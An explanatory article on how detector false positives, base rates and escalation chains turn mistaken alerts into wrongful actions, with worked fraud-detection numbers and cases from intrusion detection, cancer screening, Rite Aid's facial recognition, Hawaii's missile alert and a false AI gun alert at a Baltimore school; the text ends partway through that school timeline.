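# False positives and escalation: how AI alerts turn into wrongful high-consequence actions

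## What do a detector's error rates say about a single alert?

A detection system picks out cases that look suspicious. Hospitals run such systems on patients' vital signs, banks on payments, online platforms on posts and accounts, and police forces on faces in a crowd. An alert, or flag, marks a case as suspected before anyone has confirmed the suspicion. A false positive is an alert that is wrong because, for example, the patient is well, the payment is honest, or the passer-by is not wanted by the police. It does little harm if a clerk glances at it and moves on, but a great deal if the bank has already frozen the account or armed officers arrive before anyone has checked the alert. How often alerts are wrong can be calculated, but not from the error rate that a vendor or police force publishes for its detector alone.

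### Four outcomes and a threshold

Suppose a company runs a detector over 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are bad (fraudulent, say) and 999,000 are good. The detector catches 90% of the bad accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. Each account falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is good or bad and whether the detector flags it.

| | Bad accounts | Good accounts | Total |
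|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 (true positives) | 9,990 (false positives) | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 (false negatives) | 989,010 (true negatives) | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all checked cases that are truly what the detector looks for, here 0.1%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent or healthy cases that it flags, here 9,990 of 999,000, or 1%. Specificity is the share of those cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 99%. Sensitivity, specificity and the false-positive rate all describe cases whose true status is known. Someone reviewing an alert doesn't yet know the account's true status, so they need the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. Here it is 900 of 10,890, or 8.3%, so about eleven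 of every twelve alerts are wrong even though the detector is right about 99% of the good accounts.

Most detectors produce a score, and their operators choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. Some British police forces, for example, disregard any face-recognition match that scores below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also flags more innocent ones. Quoting only the sensitivity or only the false-positive rate is therefore close to meaningless, because a detector can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging everyone or a false-positive rate of zero by flagging nobody. The right threshold depends on what the operator does with a flag.

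Applying a threshold also discards information. An account that scores just above the threshold gets the same flag as one that scores far above it, although the higher-scoring account is more likely to be a true positive. Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009) make this point in *Likelihood ratios* about eye clinics, where disease varies by degree but a cut-off reduces test results to "positive" or "negative". A PPV is an average over strong and weak alerts.

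### From the detector to the alert

The counting in the table works for any numbers. Take N cases with a base rate p, a sensitivity s and a false-positive rate f. The detector raises N × p × s true alerts and N × (1 − p) × f false ones. The PPV is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and N cancels:

PPV = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an alert given a bad account into the probability of a bad account given an alert.

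The rule is shorter when written in odds. Before any alert, the odds that an account is bad are 1,000 to 999,000, or 1 to 999. An alert multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. Here that is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. The odds after the alert are 90 to 999, a probability of 90 / 1,089, which is again 8.3%. *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review, describes a likelihood ratio above 10 as "convincing diagnostic evidence". This detector's ratio is nine times that, yet most of its alerts are still wrong. For an alert to be more likely right than wrong, the ratio would have to exceed 999, which at 90% sensitivity means a false-positive rate below about 0.09%.

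The base rate does the damage, as a tenfold change in either direction shows.

| Bad accounts per 1,000,000 | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The number of true alerts changes with the number of bad accounts, but the number of false alerts stays almost the same because nearly everyone is innocent in every row.

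According to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a test's sensitivity and specificity are generally stable, while its predictive values vary with how common the condition is. This is roughly right, though specificity can shift when a detector is used on a different kind of person. Anyone who buys a detector on its test results therefore can't assume that its PPV will be the same in use. If the developers tested the same detector on equal numbers of bad and good accounts, the odds before an alert were 1 to 1 and its PPV was 98.9%.

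### Three figures under one name

People use "false-positive rate" for at least three quantities, and in the running example they come out very differently.

| What the figure measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of innocent cases flagged | 9,990 / 999,000 | 1% |
| Share of alerts that are wrong | 9,990 / 10,890 | 91.7% |
| Share of all decisions that are wrong | (9,990 + 100) / 1,000,000 | 1.0% |

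The same detector can correctly be described as having "1% false positives", "over 90% false positives" or "99% accuracy", because each figure measures something different. In the textbook sense, the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that are flagged, which here is 1%. The figure of over 90% is the share of alerts that are false. The share of all decisions that are wrong is also about 1%, but only because almost every account is good, and it is a poor guide when true cases are rare. A program that flagged nobody would be wrong about 1,000 accounts in a million, an error rate of 0.1%, or a tenth of the detector's.

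This confusion also appears in medical journals. During the COVID-19 pandemic, two physicians, Mark Ebell and Henry Barry, published a table in which the "false-positive rate" of antibody tests varied with the prevalence of the disease. In *Beware of the Differing Definitions for the False-Positive Rate*, Stovitz and Thompson (2021) objected that the rate, as usually defined, can't vary with prevalence, because a test with 96% specificity has a 4% false-positive rate at every prevalence. The table gave the share of positive results that were wrong, which statisticians call the "false discovery rate". Ebell and Barry accepted the point about usage and replied that they had borrowed the term because they knew of no common one for this quantity. Their critics agreed that it was the quantity a doctor with a positive result needs.

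A false alert rate can be calculated per face scanned or per alert, and police figures from London show how much the two can differ. The Metropolitan Police's announcement *Live facial recognition helping to make the capital safer* gives a false alert rate of "just 0.0003%" from more than three million faces scanned. POST reports 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were true. The ten false alerts are 0.0003% of the faces scanned and about 0.5% of the alerts, both of which are good results. The British Transport Police then scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, as the campaign group Big Brother Watch reported in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That is again a false alert rate of 0.0003% per face. One alert is too few to judge the cameras by, but the two results show that a rate of 0.0003%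 per face is compatible with a PPV of either 99.5% or zero.

The larger London trial also shows that, under Bayes' rule, a search for rare targets can produce mostly correct alerts if the false-positive rate is low enough. If the cameras missed few people, wanted faces made up roughly 0.07% of those scanned, a smaller share than the bad accounts in the running example. The PPV was still high because the false-positive rate was about 3,000 times lower than 1%.

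### Intrusion detection: an argument and a measurement

An intrusion detection system monitors the activity logs of a computer network and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) worked out how good such a system must be for its alarms to be worth answering. He used an imaginary small site with a few tens of workstations, which produces 1,000,000 log records a day, and grouped these into 100,000 events of ten records each. The site suffers two intrusions a day, each confined to one event, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000 events. One security officer, who probably has other duties, answers the alarms.

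When the base rate is this low, sensitivity has little effect on the PPV. A detector that catches every attack and wrongly flags one innocent event in 100,000 has a PPV of 66%. Lowering its sensitivity to 70% reduces the PPV only to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, the PPV falls to about 2%, even if the detector still catches every attack. The officer then gets 100 false alarms a day along with two real ones, and at that point, in Axelsson's words, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He concluded that such systems are limited more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognise attacks. Several of the published detectors he compared had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high for his site, while a few came close to the required rate.

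The paper is named after the base-rate fallacy, people's tendency to ignore the base rate when judging such probabilities. Axelsson illustrated it with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, which Axelsson admitted had surprised him too.

The inputs were the weak part of his argument. He called his probabilities subjective. Nobody had tested how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he had to rely on studies of operators in plant control, for instance in power stations and paper mills.

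Real figures on this scale came much later, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It uses some 115 million alerts from the nine-member security operations centre (the team that watches an organisation's network) at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Alerts averaged about 134,000 a day between 2018 and 2020 and about 24,000 a day from late 2020 to mid-2022, by which time the centre had tuned its rules and begun to block some traffic automatically. Of the 14.4 million alerts in the later period, 1,114 belonged to attacks that succeeded, or about one in 13,000.

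The PPV here is about 0.01% if the detector's job is to find successful attacks, but at least 27% if its job is to find any attacks, successful or not. At least 27% of the alerts recorded real attacks that failed. Another 49% were what security staff call benign triggers, where the rule correctly matched the event it describes but the event had an acceptable explanation, such as an outside firm testing the network's defences under contract. Yang and colleagues could not determine the cause of the remaining 24%. This breakdown makes the measurement a less straightforward confirmation of Axelsson than Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. They call it consistent with his constraint, which they regard as still a primary driver of alert fatigue, the decline in attention and response that follows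 many false or useless alerts.

It also matters whether one counts alerts or attacks. A single break-in in November 2021, through a database account with no password, produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts, and two other attacks produced the remaining 13. The first alert came at 03:44, two minutes after the break-in, and an analyst recognised the incident at 07:11. Over the full four years, four of the eleven successful attacks raised no relevant alert, so the centre had mediocre sensitivity despite the large number of alerts. These figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network, and a bank's would differ. The low share of attacks is still relevant to anyone who tests detectors because, as Yang and colleagues point out, public test data usually contain a far larger share.

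Better use of the same alerts can raise the PPV a good deal. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) combined weak signals from the alert data of a company with more than 50,000 employees, and their model found all 592 attacks with two false positives. An easier remedy is to add an exception to a rule that produces many false alerts. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, tracked nine years of changes to a public collection of detection rules and counted 1,642 additions of exceptions and 304 removals. Each exception reduces false alerts but may also cause the detector to miss attacks, so error rates from an old test may no longer apply to the current detector.

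### What the alert sets off

All of these rates describe the detector, but the harm from a false alert depends on the action it triggers. In its later period, the Illinois centre responded to 44.9% of its alerts by automatically and temporarily blocking the internet address behind them. About 2.5 million of those 6.5 million alerts, or nearly four in ten, turned out to be benign triggers. That proportion is tolerable when the result is a temporary block, but it would be unacceptable if the result were an arrest.

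Screening more people means wrongly flagging more people, even if the PPV stays the same. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) discusses the European Union's screening of air passengers' booking data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. It cites an estimate that a system with 99.9% accuracy would still produce 500,000 false positives a year. A frequent flyer risks being wrongly flagged on every screened trip. EU law requires a person to check each match before the police or border guards receive it, so the number of innocent travellers they stop depends on that check as well as on the algorithm.

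In the running example, the harm from false alerts depends on the escalation rule, the rule in software or in procedure that decides what follows an alert. If a flag only puts an account on a clerk's list, and the clerk needs five minutes for each, checking the 9,990 false alerts takes about 830 hours and the customers notice nothing. If a flag freezes the account, 9,990 innocent customers lose access to their money so that the company can stop 900 bad accounts, a ratio of about eleven to one. The sensitivity, the false-positive rate, the base rate and the PPV are the same in both cases.

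## How does an escalation rule make the errors worse?

An escalation rule usually governs an escalation chain, the sequence of steps, people and organisations from the alert to the final action. A detector raises an alert, and a person or another program sorts it by type or urgency. In a hand-off, the alert then passes to another person, system or organisation. The recipient decides what to do, and a person or program carries out the decision. Some chains run entirely in software, while others involve several organisations.

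Rite Aid, an American pharmacy company, used this kind of escalation in its stores. The details that follow are allegations from a court complaint by the US consumer-protection regulator, the FTC (2023). Cameras photographed shoppers' faces, and software compared them with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people whom Rite Aid suspected of theft or other offences. If a comparison scored above a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, the software sent an alert to employees' phones with two photographs and an instruction. For most people on the watchlist, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. For some, it was "911 Alert", which required employees to tell the police that "a potentially violent or dangerous subject has entered the store". Rite Aid told staff to act if they believed the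 match was accurate. Staff recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020, even though the company generally kept no record of how alerts turned out.

A chain like this can increase the number of innocent people harmed by an error, and it can make a weak alert look strong. This happens when the detector repeats its checks, when flags accumulate, when a threshold meant for review is used to trigger action, when an alert is handed off without its uncertainty, when a lack of response triggers the action, when alerts spread faster than their corrections, and when organisations copy one another's flags.

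### Repeated checks

The error rate of a single check understates the risk to anyone whom the detector checks again and again. At a false-positive rate of f, a good account gets through one check without a flag with probability 1 − f, and through n independent checks with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of at least one false alert is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

A rule that freezes an account at its first flag freezes more good accounts the longer it runs. If a good account has a 1% chance of being flagged each month, its chance of being flagged at least once in a year is 11.4%. In the running example, the detector would flag about 113,500 good accounts over the year, compared with 9,990 in a single check. If it checked every day, 97.4% of good accounts would get at least one flag. Even if the monthly checks catch all 1,000 bad accounts, these make up only 0.9% of the accounts flagged during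 the year, down from 8.3% after one check.

Medicine has the best figures on this because screening programmes test the same people for decades. *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result* (White and Algeri, 2023) applies the formula to American screening guidelines for five cancers and six sexually transmitted diseases. A healthy non-smoking woman who has no pregnancies and attends every recommended test has an 85.5% chance of at least one false positive in her life. The figure for a comparable man who skips the optional prostate test is 38.9%. The risk depends on how often people take a test as well as how accurate it is. *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* models a test for hidden blood in the stool, taken from age 50. With 98% specificity and testing every two years, about 18% of healthy people get a false positive by age 74.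 Yearly testing raises this to about 30%, and a specificity of 92% raises it above 50% even with testing every two years.

Both calculations rest on models, and White and Algeri assumed that each test result is independent of the ones before it. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) used records of nearly three million mammograms from 903,495 women. Among women screened every year with standard digital mammography, 8.2% of examinations led to a false recall, meaning that the clinic called the woman back for more tests and no cancer turned up within a year. Ho and colleagues estimated that 56.3% of women screened this way would have at least one false recall over ten years, which is close to the 57.5% that the formula gives if results are independent. They had to estimate the ten-year figure because the average woman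 in the data had only about three examinations.

False alerts also tend to fall on the same people, which an overall figure hides. For women who began yearly digital screening in their forties, the ten-year risk of a false positive was 39.7% if their breasts were almost entirely fatty and 74.2% if the tissue was mostly dense, which makes a mammogram harder to read. *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms* found that, over ten screening visits, 45.2% of women with a history of a breast lump had a false positive, compared with 17.2% of women without one.

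At the extreme, the detector flags the same 9,990 good accounts every month, perhaps because their owners receive their income in irregular lump sums, and never flags any other good account. The table compares this case with independent errors and with an intermediate case, in which one good account in ten has a false-positive rate of 10% a month and the rest have a rate of zero. In every row, the average rate is 1% a month and the detector produces 119,880 false alerts over the year.

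| How the false alerts fall | Good accounts flagged at least once | Good accounts flagged three times or more |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, 1% a month for every account | about 113,500 | about 200 |
| 10% a month for one account in ten | about 71,700 | about 11,100 |
| On the same accounts every month | 9,990 | 9,990 |

When errors are correlated, fewer people get any false alerts, but many more get several. Checking an account in the bottom row again doesn't help, because the new check will make the same mistake. Some hospitals mute a sepsis alert for several hours after it first fires, so that one error doesn't produce a dozen alerts.

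A poor entry on a watchlist can cause repeated errors too. According to the FTC, a single Rite Aid entry produced over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 stores from Los Angeles to New Hampshire. Employees asked several shoppers to leave because of these alerts.

### Adding up flags

Many organisations wait for a second or third flag before they act, which is a sensible precaution if the flags are independent. In the running example, the odds that an account is bad start at 1 to 999. Two independent detectors of the same quality would each multiply those odds by 90, so an account flagged by both would have an 89.0% probability of being bad. But if the second detector is the same model under another name, or draws on the same list of suspicious addresses, its alert just repeats the first one and the probability stays at 8.3%.

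Most pairs of detectors fall somewhere between these cases. The important rate is how often the second detector also flags a good account that the first wrongly flagged. In the table below, both detectors have the error rates of the running example.

| Share of the first detector's false alerts that the second repeats | Bad accounts with two flags | Good accounts with two flags | PPV of two flags |
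|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 810 | 100 | 89.0% |
| 10% | 810 | 999 | 44.8% |
| 50% | 810 | 4,995 | 14.0% |
| 100% (a copy) | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |

An overlap of one in ten is enough to make a double flag more likely wrong than right. The detectors' separate error rates are identical in every row, so finding the overlap requires running both detectors on the same innocent cases and counting how many both flag. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes a measure for a related problem, in which every system in a group gets the same person wrong. The measure is the observed rate of such failures divided by the rate expected if errors were independent. In the 50% row, both detectors wrongly flag 0.5% of good accounts, while independence predicts 0.01%, so the ratio is 50.

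AI systems appear to share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A more accurate second detector may therefore be less independent of the first.

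A second AI system often checks the first. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies running AI models commonly have fast classifiers screen every exchange and slower, more thorough ones re-examine whatever is flagged. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested a similar pairing on a different task, the grading of essays, chatbot replies and exam answers. A classifier graded first, and language models from three other vendors graded the same work. When the classifier was confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. With another classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The correct answers came from human graders who often disagreed, so some of these shared errors may reflect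 doubtful labels. The percentages can't be assumed to hold for fraud or weapons detection, but they are a good reason not to count agreement between two AI systems as confirmation until someone has measured how often they make the same errors.

Strike systems, which punish a user after a set number of flags, run the same risk over time. Suppose the company in the running example closed accounts after three flags in a year. If the detector's errors were independent from month to month, about 200 good customers would lose their accounts. If it wrongly flagged the same customers every month, 9,990 would lose them.

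The number of errors also depends on how the rule combines signals. Suppose the company acts when either of two independent detectors raises a flag. It catches 990 bad accounts but also acts against 19,880 good ones, a PPV of 4.7%. If it acts only when both detectors raise a flag, it catches 810 bad accounts and acts against 100 good ones. Correlation between the detectors makes the "either" rule less harmful and the "both" rule less useful. If the detectors are copies of each other, the two rules give identical results.

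A watchlist is an "any of these" rule with thousands of parts, because one match is enough for an alert. If software wrongly matches a face to a given entry once in a million comparisons, and errors are independent, a list of 20,000 entries will produce alerts for 2.0% of innocent shoppers. Each addition to the list raises that rate slightly. According to the FTC, Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible".

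### One threshold for looking and for acting

At Rite Aid, the response to a match depended on why staff had put the person on the watchlist, regardless of how strong the match was. Employees were to "Observe and Provide Customer Service" for one category and call the police for another, and a borderline match was enough for either. The response was based on the seriousness of the alleged offence, which has no bearing on whether the shopper is the person in the photograph.

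The same thing can happen gradually. Say the company in the running example chose its threshold when a flag only put an account on a clerk's list. It wanted to miss few bad accounts and could tolerate the false alerts. A stricter threshold would have caught 600 bad accounts and wrongly flagged about 500 good ones, for a PPV of 55%. A year later the clerks are overworked, and a manager has the software freeze flagged accounts automatically, without changing the threshold. The company now freezes 9,990 good accounts, about twenty times as many as it would have at the stricter setting. The people who tuned the detector chose a suitable threshold for its original use, and the manager may never have known it could be changed.

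This kind of reuse is easy to miss when one organisation sets the threshold and another decides on the response. In Salon, Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson of the University of Virginia write that vendors or agencies quietly set the thresholds of police AI tools, although these settings determine when police action begins. A police force that uses a product at its default setting accepts the vendor's trade-off between missed threats and false alarms, which the vendor may have chosen with a very different response in mind.

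### From a score to a stated fact

A score is already easy to misread, because it depends on the base rate in the developers' test data. Suppose a model's scores are correct for test data in which half the accounts are bad. A score of 0.95 then multiplies the odds that an account is bad by 19, which in the running example gives a probability of 1.9%. A clerk who reads the score as "95% certain" overestimates that probability by a factor of fifty.

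The threshold then turns the score into a yes, and the alert leaves out the number. The clerk who receives the alert writes in a report that "the system identified the account as fraudulent". The bank's investigator, who has only the report, tells another bank that the customer "was involved in fraud". Both have shortened what they received in a way that would go unnoticed in an office, but the customer is still almost certainly honest. Lungu and Johnson write that "AI systems produce probabilities, and people treat them as certainties." In one of their examples, Baltimore officers handcuffed a student at his high school after a camera misidentified his bag of crisps as a gun.

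Rite Aid's alerts generally left out the confidence score, so employees couldn't tell a strong match from one that had barely passed the threshold. The FTC alleged that low-scoring matches were more often false and were significantly more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas. An employee who followed the "911 Alert" instruction told the police about a dangerous person in the shop, using prescribed wording that didn't mention a computer match. According to the FTC's summary of the case, the company had no reasonable basis for thinking that any given alert was likely to be right.

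Keeping the evidence in the alert doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it. Rite Aid's employees did get both photographs. In one incident, the software matched a Black woman to a watchlist image that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised the mistake.

Uncertainty also gets lost when conclusions rest on earlier conclusions. A US Senate committee that examined the intelligence on Iraq's weapons found that analysts had built new assessments on older ones "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments", which it called "layering", as the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* reports. A conclusion can be doubtful even when each judgment behind it is a good one. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that an account belongs to a certain person, 80% sure that, if so, the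 person controls a second account, and 80% sure that, if so, the second account received stolen money. The chance that all three are true is 51%, but a file that records each step as established will present the result as certain.

### When nobody answers

Many chains include a timer and take a default action if nobody responds before it runs out. The default may be to release the case, hold it or carry out the penalty.

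A company might email every flagged customer and freeze the account unless the customer replies within two days. If 70% of the good customers and 20% of the bad ones reply in time, the company freezes 2,997 good accounts and 720 bad ones. The PPV rises from 8.3% to 19.4% because bad customers are less likely to reply, but four in five frozen accounts still belong to honest people. If bad customers reply as often as good ones, as fraudsters watching the inbox may well do, silence is not evidence of fraud and the PPV stays at 8.3%. The good customers whose accounts are frozen are those who were travelling or ill, or whose contact details were out of date.

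A woman's dispute with Halifax, a British bank, reached the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints between customers and financial firms. Halifax had closed her account and recorded a fraud marker against her at Cifas, the national fraud database. The bank said that it had investigated fully and had added the marker because she hadn't answered its questions about transactions on the account. The woman denied any fraud, said that she had lost her bank card, and learned of the marker from Cifas more than a year after the bank had added it. Michigan's unemployment agency automated a similar inference, with software that could find fraud when a claimant didn't answer a questionnaire.

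Staff may also fail to respond in time, and the default action then determines whom the backlog harms. The company's 10,890 alerts need about 900 hours of checking at five minutes each. If its clerks have 400 hours before the timer runs out, they get through 4,800 alerts and leave 6,090. If the default is to freeze, the company freezes about 5,590 good accounts that no one has checked, and if the default is to release, it releases about 500 bad ones. Hiring more clerks would reduce either number, but the company has less reason to hire them when the default is to freeze, because the delay hurts its customers more than it hurts the company.

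Acting by default makes sense where a delay would do more harm than a mistake. A missile warning that needs approval from twenty people is useless. But acting by default also leaves a recipient who doubts the alert with no way to stop the escalation.

### Late corrections

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false warning to people throughout the state that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. An employee had mistaken an exercise for a real attack, but the message then went through the same kind of automatic chain that carries a detector's alerts. *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), testimony to a US Senate committee on behalf of the Federal Communications Commission, the American communications regulator, explains that one employee could issue a live alert without a second person's approval. Most broadcasters in the system and the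 four national mobile carriers passed the alert on automatically within seconds. None of them had discretion to question whether an alert was genuine.

Nobody had built a way to correct a false alert as quickly as one could be sent, and the checklist for the exercise had no procedure for doing so. The agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that there was no missile, and 38 minutes to send a correction through the channels that had carried the warning, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. McGinnis noted that some broadcasters hadn't relayed the false alert because their equipment wasn't set to forward it automatically. She described this as a fault that was being fixed. It would have been a fault in a real attack, but that morning it spared some people a fright.

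A correction can also fail to reach everyone who received the alert. Suppose a bank shares a mistaken flag with ten other firms and later withdraws it, and each firm independently has a 90% chance of processing the withdrawal. By the same formula as for repeated checks, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9^10, or about 35%. In the other 65% of cases, at least one firm still has the customer flagged after the bank has cleared them.

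Private notes make errors even harder to correct, because deleting an entry from a shared database doesn't delete other firms' notes about it. One man complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service about Lloyds Bank, which was closing his account. Cifas confirmed to him that it held nothing against his name, date of birth or addresses, and the firm that had supposedly placed a marker told him that it hadn't. But Lloyds had its own note from 2021 of a marker from that firm. The ombudsman's investigator relied on this evidence and didn't uphold his complaint. The marker may have been justified at the time.

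### Copied flags

The Financial Ombudsman Service's complaints guide, *Fraud markers*, calls these markers a valuable tool against fraud but warns that a mistaken one can stop customers from opening an account or lead a bank to close the one they have. One customer lost his main bank account without warning in March 2025, then discovered that a different bank, Virgin Money, had lodged a Cifas marker against him in 2021. He told the Financial Ombudsman Service that he had never opened an account there and suspected that someone had misused his identity. Virgin Money stood by the marker. If he was right, the mistaken marker had been in the database for years, where any member firm could see it.

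Sharing a warning distorts the probability estimate only if someone counts a copy as a new finding. Suppose bank A flags an account with the detector from the running example, banks B and C add the flag to their own systems because A has it, and bank D looks the customer up and finds three flags. If D treats them as independent alerts, it multiplies the odds by 90 three times and gets a probability of 99.9%. The correct probability is 8.3%, because only bank A ran the detector. Bank A may later see the flags at B and C and mistake them for confirmation.

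Tests with real antivirus products have shown that one company's false detection can spread to others. A German computer magazine made a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many companies' scanners and displays the verdicts. Some months later, more than 20 scanners were detecting the file. Kaspersky then repeated the test with 20 harmless files, marking ten as malicious. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies were detecting those ten, Kaspersky reported in Securelist's *On the way to better testing*. It thought that some of these detections came from the other scanners' own overly sensitive rules, but that copying had clearly played a part. The chief executive of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security (2015) that both firms had experimented with ways to expose companies that accepted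 their rivals' reports without checking them.

The companies had a reason to copy. Magazines ranked antivirus products by running them on hundreds of thousands of files, too many for the testers to verify by hand, so testers often classed a file as malicious because several scanners already did. If the file was actually harmless, a company that correctly left it alone lost marks. A bank that keeps a customer whom three other banks have rejected is in a similar position. If the customer turns out to be a fraudster, the bank will have to explain why it ignored the warnings, but no one will ask a bank to explain why it turned away an honest customer.

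Organisations that use similar software can end up rejecting the same people without copying anything. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 employers each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so error doesn't explain the whole gap. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a single shared algorithm raises the risk of shutting people out everywhere. They add that one system combining many algorithms can perform at least as well as the same algorithms deciding separately, and often better. This is a fair caution against blaming uniformity itself, but the bank that sees three copied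 flags has the more specific problem of combining signals without knowing where they came from.

### When escalation reduces error

An escalation chain is supposed to filter out false alerts, and it often does. A cheap, sensitive detector flags many cases, and each later step clears some of those flagged wrongly, so that few false alerts lead to the final action. In the mammography data of Ho and colleagues, 9.0% of all standard digital examinations led to a false recall, but only 1.2% led to a false recommendation of a biopsy. The extra images cleared about seven in eight of the women whom the screening had wrongly flagged. Filtering can also remain effective over repeated screening. In *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms*, 18.2% of women had at least one false-positive test over ten visits, but only 1.5% had a false-positive referral.

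The condition for this can be stated exactly. Take the cases that reach a given step, after everything the earlier steps have done. Let s be the share of the true cases among them that the step passes on, and f the share of the false ones. The step multiplies the odds that a case is real by s / f, so it raises the PPV if and only if s is greater than f. Over a chain of k steps, starting from the base rate p,

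final odds = p / (1 − p) × (s₁ / f₁) × (s₂ / f₂) × … × (sₖ / fₖ)

Every rate after the first must come from cases that the earlier steps let through. The calculation with copied alerts went wrong because it used the second detector's likelihood ratio for accounts in general, which was 90, when the ratio for accounts the first detector had already flagged was 1. A step doesn't have to be fully independent of the earlier ones to help, as long as it can still tell true cases from false ones among those that reach it. A step that discards half of its cases at random halves the number of wrongful actions, meaning actions against people who were not true cases, but it also discards half of the remaining true cases, so the PPV stays the same. Even a good filter loses some true cases. If two steps each pass on 90% of the true cases that reach them, 81% remain.

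Rao and Callison-Burch found that a chain gains little when its steps fail on the same cases. They simulated a cascade in which a cheap classifier kept the verdicts it was confident about and sent the rest to a language model. With fallback models from the same cheap tier as those they first tested, no cascade beat the best single system by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. The cascades saved money, but the fallback was seldom right where the classifier was wrong.

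A human reviewer is also a second test and has to meet the same condition. Suppose a clerk checks the 10,890 flagged accounts against identity documents and payment records that the detector never used, and escalates 95% of the bad accounts and 5% of the good ones. The company then freezes 855 bad accounts and about 500 good ones, for a PPV of 63%. If the clerk instead sees only the detector's verdict and its stated reason, and escalates 95% of the bad accounts and 90% of the good ones, the company freezes 855 bad accounts and 8,991 good ones, for a PPV of 8.7%.

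## How do false alerts lead to armed police stops and arrests?

On 20 October 2025, officials in Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewed a false gun alert and cancelled it within two minutes. Armed police still arrived at Kenwood High School seventeen minutes later, because the alert had reached them by a route that bypassed those officials. The police detained four teenagers, including 16-year-old Taki Allen, the student with the bag of crisps.

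### Kenwood High School, minute by minute

Omnilert, a security company in Virginia, sells software that searches footage from existing cameras for objects that look like guns. In the intended process described in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's monitoring staff review any alert that passes a set threshold before school security staff receive it. School officials then decide whether to call the police.

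Most of the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The dispatch time comes from a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. No court has yet ruled on the students' allegations.

| Time | What happened | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 p.m. | The software flags Allen, and Omnilert's staff approve the alert | A first check that repeats the detector's error |
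| 7:04 | The alert goes out to school and police staff | One message for people who decide and people who only need to know |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant cancel it | A filter that works |
| 7:06–7:17 | The principal misses the cancellation | A correction that is easier to overlook than the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct | A hand-off that bypasses the reviewers |
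| 7:21 | The police send officers | A doubtful alert treated as a report of a weapon |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives | A severe action with no new check |

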